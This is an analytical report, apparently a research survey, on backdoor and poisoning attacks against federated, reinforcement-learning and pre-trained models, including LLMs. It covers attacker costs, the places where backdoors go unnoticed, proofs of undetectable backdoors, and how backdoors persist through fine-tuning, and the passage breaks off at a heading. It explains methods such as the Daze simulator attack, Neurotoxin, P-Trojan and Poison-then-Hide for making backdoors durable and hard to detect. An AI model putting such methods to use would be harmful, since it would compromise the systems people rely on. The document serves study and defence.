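| FedLab (UESTC) | simulation | no | none |
| PFLlib (SJTU) | simulation | no | none |
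| Flower (Cambridge) | simulation | yes | Bulyan, Krum |

Only three of the 14 list a defence against poisoning. The table is weak evidence about live systems because six of the 14 are described as simulators only, and because it shows what the software supports rather than what operators have switched on or added themselves.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a careful attacker would not use model replacement, because more than half of the industrial platforms lack secure aggregation and a server could therefore see the enlarged update. But four of the nine platforms do offer secure aggregation, and three of the others list homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up encrypted updates and can also hide individual ones.

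### The cost of controlling clients

Even 1% of clients may be far more than an attacker could control. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) used earlier surveys and discussions with experts to estimate how many clients an attacker could realistically compromise. An attacker who only changes the data on phones might compromise up to 0.1% of clients. An attacker who changes the model updates has to break into the phone's software, and might compromise up to 0.01%.

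Google's keyboard app, which uses federated learning, had about a billion installations. If each is a client, an attacker would need 100,000 phones to control 0.01% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate $25 per device, so buying the phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would then have to unlock them, avoid anti-abuse checks and keep the malicious software compatible with the app. The researchers note that someone with access to so many phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

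At these limits, malicious clients would also rarely take part. If a server draws 50 clients per round, at least one is malicious in about 5% of rounds when the attacker controls 0.1% of clients, and in about 0.5% of rounds when the attacker controls 0.01%. The attack on Reddit's word-prediction model used 8 malicious users among about 80,000, which is the 0.01% limit. The edge-case attacks needed at least 0.5% of clients, five times the higher limit, and TFLlib tested 1% to 10%.

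Two of the four researchers behind these estimates worked at Google, which runs such systems. The team studied attacks that lower general accuracy, not backdoor attacks. Their limits on an attacker's access apply to both kinds of attack, but their finding that simple defences are enough may not hold for backdoors. They also assumed that the operator can keep out large numbers of fake accounts.

Without that protection, the attacker can use fake clients, which are much cheaper than compromised ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) estimates that 179 fake clients cost $179 and 170 compromised ones cost $17,000. In the paper's test with norm clipping, the fake clients reduced the model's accuracy by 1.4 points and the compromised ones by 3.0. The cost of an attack therefore depends heavily on whether the server can check that each client is a genuine device.

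The situation is different when the clients are organisations. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe systems of up to 100 banks or hospitals, all of which take part in every round. In a group of ten, one malicious member therefore makes up 10% of the clients in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such attacks unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. But a contract offers less protection against a dishonest employee who already has access to a member's system.

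### Access to an agent's training

An outside company that trains an agent can alter everything, including the rewards. An attack is harder for an outsider when the user does the training. SleeperNets and Q-Incept rewrite the agent's stored experience, which often requires malware with access to the training computer's memory, according to *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

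The developer of a simulator gains access more easily, because users install the simulator themselves. But many robotics simulators, such as MuJoCo and PyBullet, only receive an action and return the next state. The user's own program calculates the reward, so the developer can neither see nor change it. All the earlier attacks that Rathbun and colleagues compared needed access to the rewards.

The Daze attack makes the agent do worse when it ignores the trigger. When the agent sees the trigger and takes the target action, the simulation continues as if the trigger had not appeared. If it takes any other action, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while. Random actions usually lead to poor results, so the agent learns to take the target action even though every reward is genuine.

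Daze reached an ASR of at least 97.6% in four Atari games with the trigger in 0.3% of time steps. In three simulated control tasks, it reached at least 92.4% with the trigger in 1% of time steps, while adapted versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets did much worse. An extra number in the agent's input marked the triggered states in the control tasks, but a real attacker would need a trigger that a robot's sensors can detect.

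Rathbun and colleagues therefore also used visible triggers on two real robots with depth cameras, after training the policies in simulation. One robot drove into another at a crossing, and the other turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying. The ASRs reported for these tasks, 92.3% and 93.2%, were measured in simulation, so they don't show how reliably the backdoor works on the real robots.

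An attacker who supplies a simulator has to persuade people to adopt it, but doesn't need to break into their computers. The same is true of an attacker who supplies an altered training library, as in Vyas and colleagues' first attack. Developers tend to leave such code alone, partly because small changes can harm an agent's performance. A supplier of recorded data or human preferences can also alter an agent's training, but only through the part of the dataset they provide.

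### Who can publish a model

An attacker who publishes a pre-trained model needs much less access than one in either of the other settings. They can alter an existing model on their own computer and upload it to a public repository such as Hugging Face, as in Vyas and colleagues' second attack. The user then downloads and runs it voluntarily.

The attacker has to get the right people to use the backdoored model. A stranger who uploads one has to persuade users to choose it over the original provider's version, whereas a dishonest employee of that provider would reach its users immediately. The backdoor also has to suit the user's task and way of fine-tuning, which the attacker does not control.

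An attacker who poisons web text doesn't need anyone to choose their model. Almost anyone can publish 250 documents, but the attacker can't make the provider collect them or keep them after filtering. Someone at a contractor that supplies fine-tuning data can poison it more directly, though fewer people have that access.

### Evidence from real systems

Researchers carried out all the attacks described above, including those on real robots, in their own experiments. These experiments show what an attacker with the stated access could achieve, but not whether anyone has used a trained-in backdoor against a deployed system. Even the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues give for federated learning are expert estimates, not counts of recorded attacks.

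There is better evidence that attackers can tamper with the software supply chain. Vyas and colleagues cite three cases:

- **AIJacking:** a weakness in how Hugging Face handled renamed accounts, which could let someone else take over the old name and serve different files to people who still used it.
- **torchtriton:** a malicious package with the same name as a component of the PyTorch machine-learning library, which some users' computers installed instead of the real one.
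- **CVE-2024-3094:** malicious code in a widely used compression library, which could let an attacker run commands on other people's computers.

All three involved ordinary software or accounts rather than a behaviour trained into a model, so they are not examples of a backdoor attack. They do make it more plausible that an attacker could deliver a poisoned model or training library. A lack of public reports would be weak evidence of safety, since victims of a backdoor may never find out why the model got a particular input wrong.

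## Where could each kind of backdoor be noticed, and why is it often missed?

A backdoor can leave signs in the training data, the clients' updates, the rewards, the finished weights, the test results and the model's behaviour in use. Who can inspect each of these depends on the setting:

| | Federated learning | Reinforcement learning | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Each client sees its own, and the server sees none | The user, if they run the training or hold the recorded dataset | The provider sees the pre-training data, the user only their own |
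| Individual updates | The server, unless secure aggregation hides them | – | – |
| Training rewards | – | Whoever runs the training | – |
| Final weights | The server and the clients | The user | The user, unless the provider offers only remote access |
| Clean test results | The server, if it has test data, and the clients | The user | The user |
| Behaviour in use | Whoever uses the model, often on their own device | The agent's operator | The user |

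### Training data

Anyone who looked through the BadNets training images could have found 3s labelled as 4s. In federated learning, only the attacker sees the poisoned examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this rules out defences that look for outliers in the data.

A user who trains an agent can store everything it observes, but TrojDRL needed to alter as few as one in 4,000 states. The user of a pre-trained model can check all of their own examples and find nothing wrong, because any poisoned data is in the provider's training set, which the user usually can't see.

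### Client updates

A federated server that receives individual updates can look for unusual ones. But each client trains on a small, one-sided sample, so honest local models overfit, differ widely in their weights and often have low accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe this as normal in federated learning. A server that rejected every unusual or inaccurate model would also lose many honest clients.

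Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, studied how the variety in clients' data affects attacks. They measured it with an index that depends on $c$, the largest number of classes any client holds, and $C_{\max}$, the number of classes in the whole dataset:

$$HI(c) = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C_{\max}-1}.$$

With ten classes, the index is 0 if clients can hold all ten and 1 if each holds only one. As the index rose, the median attack success rate (ASR) fell and the results varied more between runs. The data held by the malicious clients often mattered more than the number of malicious clients.

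But varied data also made the attackers harder to find. Some detectors compare the direction of each update and look for clients that have overfitted to a few features. When honest clients hold only one or two classes, they overfit too, and their updates resemble the malicious ones. The attackers could also regain much of their lost effectiveness by adjusting their local training. In the main experiments, half of the clients in each round were malicious. This is far more than an attacker could expect to control on a large phone network, so the exact success rates are a poor guide to such systems.

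Each condition that an attacker's update must meet to look normal rules out some of the changes that would plant the backdoor faster. For example, a limit on the update's length forces the attacker to spread a large change over many rounds.

In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off for surveillance video. Four simulated agencies trained a joint model to recognise crimes and accidents, and one of them relabelled incidents filmed in low light as normal. When this agency attacked continuously under FedAvg, the model missed up to 77.1% of these incidents, but its clean accuracy fell by 7.51%. When it attacked only occasionally, the figures were 56.7% and 1.66%. Clean accuracy fluctuated by 2–3% anyway, so the smaller drop would be hard to notice.

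These peak figures may overstate the effect of the backdoor, since even a model without it would probably miss some incidents in the dark. Kaur and colleagues also judged how visible the attack was by the drop in clean accuracy, which doesn't show whether inspecting the updates would reveal it.

An adaptive attacker who knows which detector the server uses can train the malicious model to pass it, so a detector that catches every published attack may still miss a new one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained malicious models to pass several detectors, including one that measured how closely each submitted model resembled the joint model. The same problem arises in reinforcement and transfer learning.

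### Rewards during training

A user who trains an agent and knows the range of genuine rewards can flag any reward outside it. Rathbun and colleagues point out that this check never flags a genuine reward, and that it would catch the out-of-range rewards that TrojDRL and SleeperNets often need.

A check for out-of-range rewards has to run on the stored rewards just before the agent learns from them. SleeperNets changes rewards after the episode ends, so a check made when the environment returns them would find nothing. Even a well-timed check misses Q-Incept, which keeps its rewards within the limits, and Daze, which leaves rewards unchanged. Rathbun and colleagues warn that developers could get a false sense of security because older attacks fail under reward limits.

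### Clean test results

Anyone who can run a model can test it, but a clean test set rarely contains the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. The company can still sell applicants a service that changes the last digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves any loan.

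Suppose one ordinary input in a million contains the trigger by chance. A test set of 10,000 inputs then has about a 1% chance of containing one or more. If it contained one, the error would lower measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

Good accuracy on the downstream task is no evidence that a pre-trained encoder is safe, because attackers train backdoored encoders to perform as well as clean ones. A drop in accuracy can be a warning sign, but only a user who has a clean version of the same encoder can detect it. Testing the encoder before fine-tuning may also miss a backdoor, since some backdoors become active only afterwards.

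A normal total reward is equally weak evidence that an agent has no backdoor, because keeping the reward normal is one of the attacker's aims. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in four simulated environments. In the first, LavaWorld, the agent has to cross a small grid to a goal through the only gap in a line of lava. It observes the 7 × 7 square of cells in front of it as numbers. The trigger adds a constant to all of these numbers or multiplies them all by a constant, and the attacker wants the agent to respond by walking into the lava.

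They trained each backdoored agent in eight normal copies of the environment and two poisoned ones. The averages for about 60 agents of each kind were:

| Network and training | Reached the goal without the trigger | Reward without the trigger | Entered the lava with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, clean | 98% | 0.91 | – |
| Convolutional, backdoored | 99% | 0.92 | 98% |
| Fully connected, clean | 98% | 0.90 | – |
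| Fully connected, backdoored | 98% | 0.91 | 98% |

The success rates match partly because of how the researchers chose the agents. They stopped training once an agent exceeded a set success rate and analysed only agents that had learned the intended behaviour. A dishonest training provider could do the same and deliver only agents that pass the user's tests, but an attacker who tampers with a user's own training cannot discard the agents that fail.

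The rewards recorded in training would not have revealed the attack either. In the poisoned copies, the altered reward for entering the lava averaged 0.94 to 0.95, which is within the normal range and slightly above what the agents earned for reaching the goal.

### Triggers that occur naturally

Ashcraft and colleagues call a trigger in-distribution if it can occur naturally in the environment and out-of-distribution if it cannot. An attacker has to change the data between the sensor and the neural network to use an out-of-distribution trigger, but can use an in-distribution trigger just by arranging the right situation and letting the agent's own sensors record it.

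*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes triggers that fit the environment but are extremely rare in it. Such triggers weaken the simple defence of rejecting any observation that could not normally occur. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to examine every rare situation, and complex environments have many. If the agent fails in one of them, its operator may take the failure for an ordinary mistake.

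But the attacker has less control, because a natural trigger can also appear by chance, perhaps during the user's tests. The guarantee for SleeperNets assumes the trigger never appears by chance, so it does not cover natural triggers.

The LavaWorld results are not evidence about natural triggers. Its trigger changes the numbers after the environment has produced them, which makes it out-of-distribution by the paper's own definition. Ashcraft and colleagues developed natural triggers in the other environments:

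- **Randomized LavaWorld** and **Colorful Memory**, two more navigation tasks on a grid.
- **Modified Safety Gymnasium**, a robot-control task in which the agent chooses continuous movements.

Research on natural triggers concludes that they can take more effort to design and can be harder for the agent to learn, but that basic data poisoning is enough to plant them. This research assumed an attacker with full control of training. It is less certain that natural triggers are also harder to detect. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021), an earlier paper on the idea, offered this only as a hypothesis.

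### Behaviour in use

A backdoor must eventually change the model's behaviour, but the errors it causes look much like ordinary ones. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 93% gets 700 of every 10,000 ordinary images wrong, so ten triggered errors would not stand out. In federated learning, the errors may also occur on thousands of phones, where the server doesn't see them.

An agent's failures can be more obvious. In Rathbun and colleagues' videos, the robot trained with Daze waits several seconds at a crossing while another robot turns. When the trigger is present, it begins to stop, then continues and crashes. An operator would notice this, but too late to prevent the collision.

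A monitor might detect a drift in the agent's actions sooner. But if it checks each observation separately, it can miss a trigger spread over several steps, such as the four-action sequence that *BehaviorGuard* (2026) gives as an example.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The final weights contain everything that produces the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a thorough inspection of the weights cannot always find it.

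In their definition, honest training produces a classifier $h$ whose output is +1 or −1. The attacker's training produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input $x$ to an $x'$ for which $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish $\tilde h$ from $h$ appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

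**Black-box undetectability** means that a tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot find the backdoor. The attacker uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key creates signatures and a public key checks them. A hidden part of the model checks whether some details of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount, form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it overrides the normal output. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so only someone with the key can find inputs on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

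This works for any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who can read the model.

**White-box undetectability** is a stronger guarantee, because the tester also has the complete weights, the architecture and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. One uses random Fourier features:

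$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and stay fixed during training, which adjusts only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks like ordinary random noise but has a secret direction. Adding the key to $x$ shifts each sum inside the inner brackets by about a whole number plus a half. Since $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, every term changes sign, and so the classification flips.

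To detect this backdoor, a tester would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers expect to be too hard even for quantum computers. The proof for the second network, which uses ReLU units, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data. In both cases, the attacker trains honestly on the user's data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a user who verified every other training step would still accept the network.

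### What the proofs mean for ordinary networks

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box proof covers single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. Training changes the weights of an ordinary network, and nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution. The proof is therefore much narrower than their summary of the work, which says that nobody can detect backdoors in classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks and reports that existing defences failed to find its backdoor in the weights, but it only conjectures full white-box undetectability.

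*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the key to the Fourier-feature backdoor gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

A proven result for deep networks limits what even a tester with unlimited computing power can detect. It requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither shrink nor stretch differences too much, and whole-number inputs. This backdoor lets the attacker find two very different inputs with almost the same output, but not choose that output.

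Although undetectable backdoors exist, those planted through data poisoning may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoned backdoors would probably fail their test of undetectability. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such an attack works only if ordinary training learns the rule that separates triggered inputs from others. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

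Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance level. The defender in this argument already has examples of triggered inputs, which an unsuspecting user does not, so the result applies to working out a trigger rule, not to discovering that a model has a backdoor.

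### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to respond to a larger change. Adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

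Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed a method that doesn't depend on the size of the change. They illustrate the idea with a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, the user picks a random number $u$ and calculates

$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

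The $u$ cancels, so the result is $x+y$ if all three calls are correct. Each call fails about 15% of the time, so all three are correct at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, an error becomes very unlikely. Corrupting one particular sum gains an attacker little, because the user asks about random sums instead.

A defender can clean a machine-learning model in a similar way if the true answers follow a suitable pattern. If the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, the defender can calculate a safe answer for one input from the model's answers to others. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce an entire clean model. Neither method requires access to the weights or assumptions about how the attacker built the model.

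The assumptions about the true answers are restrictive, though, because there is no obvious reason why the labels of photographs or sentences should follow such simple rules. The cleaning also has to require fewer resources than training a new model, or the user could just train a new one. The 2024 paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real models.

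## How long does a backdoor last?

Clean training can weaken a backdoor even if nobody is looking for one. Honest clients keep sending updates after a malicious client has left, and users fine-tune the models they download. Each training step changes weights that the backdoor may depend on. How much of the backdoor remains depends on how far and in which direction those weights move, and on whether the clean data contains the trigger.

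### Success during the attack and afterwards

A high attack success rate (ASR) while the attacker is still poisoning shows that the attack can keep pace with honest training. It doesn't show what would happen if the attacker left. *SoK* therefore separates "exposure", which is success during the attack, from post-stop persistence. If $T$ is the last round in which the server uses a malicious update, the persistence after $t$ further rounds is

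$$\text{ASR-}t = \text{ASR}(w_{T+t}).$$

For a pre-trained model, the attack ends when the attacker releases it, and $t$ counts the user's own training steps.

The two measures can give very different results. When *SoK* recreated the original experiment on split triggers, every version of the attack had an ASR of 90–98% just after the last malicious update, and the rates diverged widely only during the honest rounds that followed. Yet 12 of the 19 attack studies in the review reported no results from after the attack stopped.

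Some researchers instead report persistence as a ratio. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) divide the final ASR by the initial one. By this measure, BadEdit, which edits a model's weights directly, had 100% persistence on one model, although its ASR was only 49% at release and 55% at the end. An attack whose ASR fell from 100% to 60% would have a lower ratio but still succeed more often. The figures below are therefore the remaining ASR.

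### What one clean training step does

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, explain survival with a short calculation. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the model's loss on triggered inputs when the attacker's chosen outputs count as correct, so a low value means a strong backdoor. Let $g_{\text{bd}}$ be the gradient of this loss and $g_{\text{clean}}$ the gradient of the user's ordinary loss. A clean training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{clean}}$, and the backdoor loss becomes approximately

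$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{clean}}) \;\approx\; L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{bd}}^{\top} g_{\text{clean}}.$$

Suppose the backdoor loss is 0.10 and $\eta = 0.01$:

| Inner product of the gradients | Backdoor loss after the step | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.08 | stronger |
| 0 | 0.10 | none |
| −2 | 0.12 | weaker |

The inner product is positive when changes that improve the model on clean data also help the backdoor. It is zero when, for example, clean training and the backdoor depend on different weights.

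The loss on triggered inputs can change without changing the attack success rate (ASR). With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a loss of 0.10 on a triggered input means the model gives the attacker's label a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 0.12 means about 89%. If there are only two labels, the prediction changes when the loss passes 0.69, where the probability drops below 50%. If the loss rose from 0.10 by 0.02 per step, this would take about 30 steps. The ASR could look stable for most of that time and then fall quickly.

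The approximation works only for small steps. Both gradients change as the weights change, so the inner product at the start doesn't determine what happens over thousands of steps. The formula also leaves out curvature. At a minimum of the backdoor loss, $g_{\text{bd}}$ is zero and the formula predicts no change, but a step away from the minimum usually raises the loss. The next term in the expansion is

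$$\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{\text{clean}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{clean}},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss. If the product after $\eta^2$ is 400, this term adds 0.02, as much as an inner product of −2 would. Many training programs also rescale the gradient before each step, so the weights don't move in exactly the direction the formula assumes.

Despite these limits, the account fits some of the evidence. Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model and fine-tuned them all in the same way. Among variants with roughly the same agreement between gradients, those with the weakest initial backdoors kept an ASR of 23% and those with the strongest kept up to 95%. When the initial strength was similar, variants whose gradients agreed more usually kept a higher ASR, though there were exceptions. They could not vary either property without slightly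 changing the other.

Predictions from the starting gradients can fail. Cui and colleagues compared an ordinary trigger with one whose gradient agreed more closely with that of the clean task. The cosine similarity, which has the same sign as the inner product, was 0.20 for the ordinary trigger and 0.60 for the other. After clean fine-tuning, the second trigger still had an ASR of 100%, but the ordinary trigger's had fallen from 100% to 70%, even though a positive similarity should have helped it. The formula doesn't strictly apply here, because they measured the gradients at the model's last layer of features instead of its weights.

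### Federated learning after the attacker leaves

In *SoK*'s main experiment on CIFAR-10, a single attacker's backdoor kept about a third of its attack success rate (ASR) over 100 honest rounds. A backdoor planted by four attackers with the same trigger started with a higher ASR and kept about three-fifths of it. With 14 attackers, the ASR was 48.7 percentage points higher than with one attacker at the start of the honest rounds and 58.2 points higher at the end.

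How attackers divide the trigger also affects how long the backdoor lasts. *SoK* tested having each of the four attackers train on two neighbouring pieces instead of one. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's ASR after 100 honest rounds was 10 to 14 points higher than with single pieces, and about the same as with the whole trigger.

Results from different studies are hard to compare because persistence depends on the task and on when it is measured. The review cites the FCBA attack, which gives 14 clients different combinations of trigger pieces. After 120 honest rounds, it kept an ASR of 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on German traffic signs. Another attack kept an ASR of 86.7% after 100 rounds, but that was the best of three runs, so its typical persistence may be lower.

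Neurotoxin, a method from 2022, is meant to make a backdoor last by putting it in weights that honest clients rarely change. Suppose a model has two weights and the honest gradient is $(4,\ 0.01)$. A backdoor that depends on the first weight might have the gradient $(-1,\ 0)$, so its inner product with the honest gradient is −4. With a learning rate of 0.01, each honest step raises the backdoor loss by 0.04. If the backdoor depends on the second weight instead, its gradient is $(0,\ -1)$, the inner product is −0.01, and each step raises the loss by only 0.0001. The separation is less clean in a real network, because changes in other weights also alter the signals the backdoor depends on.

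Kaur and colleagues cite Neurotoxin as evidence that this can make backdoors durable, mainly in language and image tasks. An adapted version failed to help a lone attacker in *SoK*'s tests, but this is weak evidence against their claim because the adaptation estimated the honest gradient from the joint model's previous change, without clean data. The researchers warn that it may have done worse than a well-tuned original. The review also found no study that compared the persistence of distributed attacks with Neurotoxin's on the same schedule.

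### The surveillance experiment

Kaur and colleagues used the same principle in their attack on surveillance models, STAIN-FL. The malicious agency sent changes to only the 5–25% of weights that training had changed least. The attack began in round 50 of 1,000, and 919 rounds remained after it ended. With 5% of the weights and FedAvg, the number of rounds until the ASR settled below each level was as follows:

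| Level | Occasional attack | Continuous attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 40% | 20 | 22 |
| 30% | 40 | 26 |
| 25% | 250 | 53 |
| 20% | not within 919 rounds | not within 919 rounds |

The figures are averages over five runs, and 20 rounds was the shortest time the method could record. The attack success rate (ASR) dropped quickly at first and then hardly at all. It took much longer to settle below 25% after occasional poisoning than after continuous poisoning, although its peak had been lower.

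But this was the most persistent configuration. When the agency changed 20% of the weights instead of 5%, the occasional attack settled below 20% after 77 rounds. With FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that keeps each client's model closer to the joint one, even the 5% version settled below 20% after 506 rounds.

The 20% level is also hard to interpret, because Kaur and colleagues don't report how many low-light incidents the model missed before the attack. If a model trained without the attack already missed about one in five, the remaining errors might have little to do with the backdoor. The malicious agency also held 38% of the clients' training videos and took part in every round, which gave it far more influence than a single phone among thousands would have.

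The paper's two ways of counting how long a backdoor lasts also conflict. In the most persistent case, the ASR supposedly settled below 25% after 250 rounds, yet it was also counted as at least 25% in 382 rounds. One count may come from the individual runs and the other from their average. The abstract's figure for occasional attacks under FedAvg, an average of 336 rounds above 25%, is based on the second count. The first gives an average of 120 rounds.

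### Fine-tuning a pre-trained model

Yao and colleagues' latent backdoors survived only if the user left the poisoned layers frozen. When the whole model changes, whether a backdoor survives depends on the attack, the new task and what the user does to preserve the old task.

Cui and colleagues tested several combinations on small language models. The attacker taught each model to answer a film review with "sorry, I cannot answer that" whenever the trigger appeared. The user then fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews, and afterwards on programming and mathematics problems. During the second stage, the user also mixed in some clean reviews so that the model would not forget the original task. The ASRs for a Llama model with one billion parameters were:

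| Attack | At release | After clean reviews | After code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger optimised for success at release | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P-Trojan, an attack developed by Cui and colleagues, chooses trigger words for which the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task agree. A trigger optimised only for success at release also began with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, so a test at release would not have distinguished the two. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the ASR of the release-optimised trigger fell to 4% after further training on clean reviews alone, while P-Trojan again kept 100%.

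P-Trojan was less durable when the user did nothing to preserve the original task. On the same Qwen model, fine-tuning all the weights on code and mathematics, without any film reviews, reduced its ASR to 67%. The model also became worse at classifying clean reviews:

| Second stage of fine-tuning | ASR | Accuracy on clean reviews | Accuracy on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no reviews | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
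| All weights, some clean reviews | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

The methods that protect an old skill can therefore also protect a backdoor attached to it. The abstract's claim that P-Trojan achieves over 99% persistence depends on this protection. The order of the two stages mattered little. When the user trained on code and mathematics first and clean reviews second, the final ASR was 98%.

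P-Trojan's ASR was still 100% after fine-tuning on a similar task, in which reviews had five possible ratings instead of two. However, the fixed trigger almost stopped working when the user trained on exactly the task the attacker had poisoned, so these tests don't show that similar tasks always preserve a backdoor better than unrelated ones.

### When clean data contains the trigger

A user's training data is unlikely to contain a sequence of rare words by chance, but other triggers are common. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) use the length of the input as the trigger, so the backdoor can activate, for example, whenever a conversation passes a certain number of tokens. They report that 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a reliable backdoor.

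A user could train against such a backdoor without knowing about it if their data includes long inputs with correct answers, because each of these contradicts what the attacker taught the model. Honest clients had the same effect in federated learning when they held correctly labelled photos of green cars. But a common trigger also gives the backdoor more chances to do harm before anyone retrains the model, and nobody has to place the trigger deliberately.

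Some developers want trigger-activated behaviour to last. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe secret triggers that make a model identify its maker or refuse unsafe requests. They argue that watermarks planted this way often survive fine-tuning better than watermarks added as a model generates text. A method that removed every hidden trigger would presumably remove the useful ones too.

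### Backdoors that appear after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor that did nothing in the released model. In terms of the calculation above, the attacker releases a model designed so that its backdoor loss starts high and falls during clean training. The attacker has to anticipate the user's task well enough to predict the direction of that training.

Jin and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind, the Finetuning-Activated Backdoor (FAB). The attacker uses meta-learning, which means optimising the released weights for how they will behave after further training. In their own attack, Poison-then-Hide, the attacker first teaches an image encoder the backdoor together with a task like the user's, then trains the encoder to ignore the trigger. The user's fine-tuning restores the encoder's response to the trigger.

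Fine-tuning all of the encoder's weights raised the ASR of Poison-then-Hide by 57 points on average. In one test on satellite photos with a CLIP encoder, FAB's backdoor was visible at first, and the same fine-tuning lowered its ASR by 97.9 points, the opposite of what its attacker wanted. The ASR of a latent backdoor stayed at 2% throughout.

A harder test used different datasets for the attacker and the user. In one version, the user fine-tuned on tissue images from three hospitals and tested on a fourth. In another, the attacker had one collection of satellite photos and the user had a different one. Jin and colleagues counted a success only if the trigger changed the model's answer to the attacker's class, and they left out images that already belonged to that class. The success rates with ResNet-50, a standard image network, were:

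| Attack | Tissue images | Satellite photos |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 71.8% | 87.5% |
| FAB | 58.3% | 17.9% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 63.3% | 12.3% |
| Latent backdoor | 1.9% | 0.1% |

The lead on satellite photos is clear. On tissue images, the 95% confidence intervals for the top three attacks extend 12 to 18 points on each side, so their order is less certain. The stricter count also matters for tissue images, where Poison-then-Hide scored 91.9% by a looser count that includes images of the attacker's class.

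Tests before release can miss these backdoors. A model repository's operators could add the correct trigger to an encoder's inputs, see no effect, and publish a model that becomes dangerous once someone adapts it. To look for the backdoor, they would have to fine-tune the encoder on a plausible task and test the result. They can't do this for every task users might choose, so each user also needs to test the adapted model, and to test it again after any later training. Jin and colleagues found that a backdoor suppressed by a defence could return after more fine-tuning on clean data.

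However, Poison-then-Hide needs data from a similar task and a target class with the same meaning as one of the user's classes. Its developers don't claim that it transfers to unrelated tasks.

### Robot models after fine-tuning

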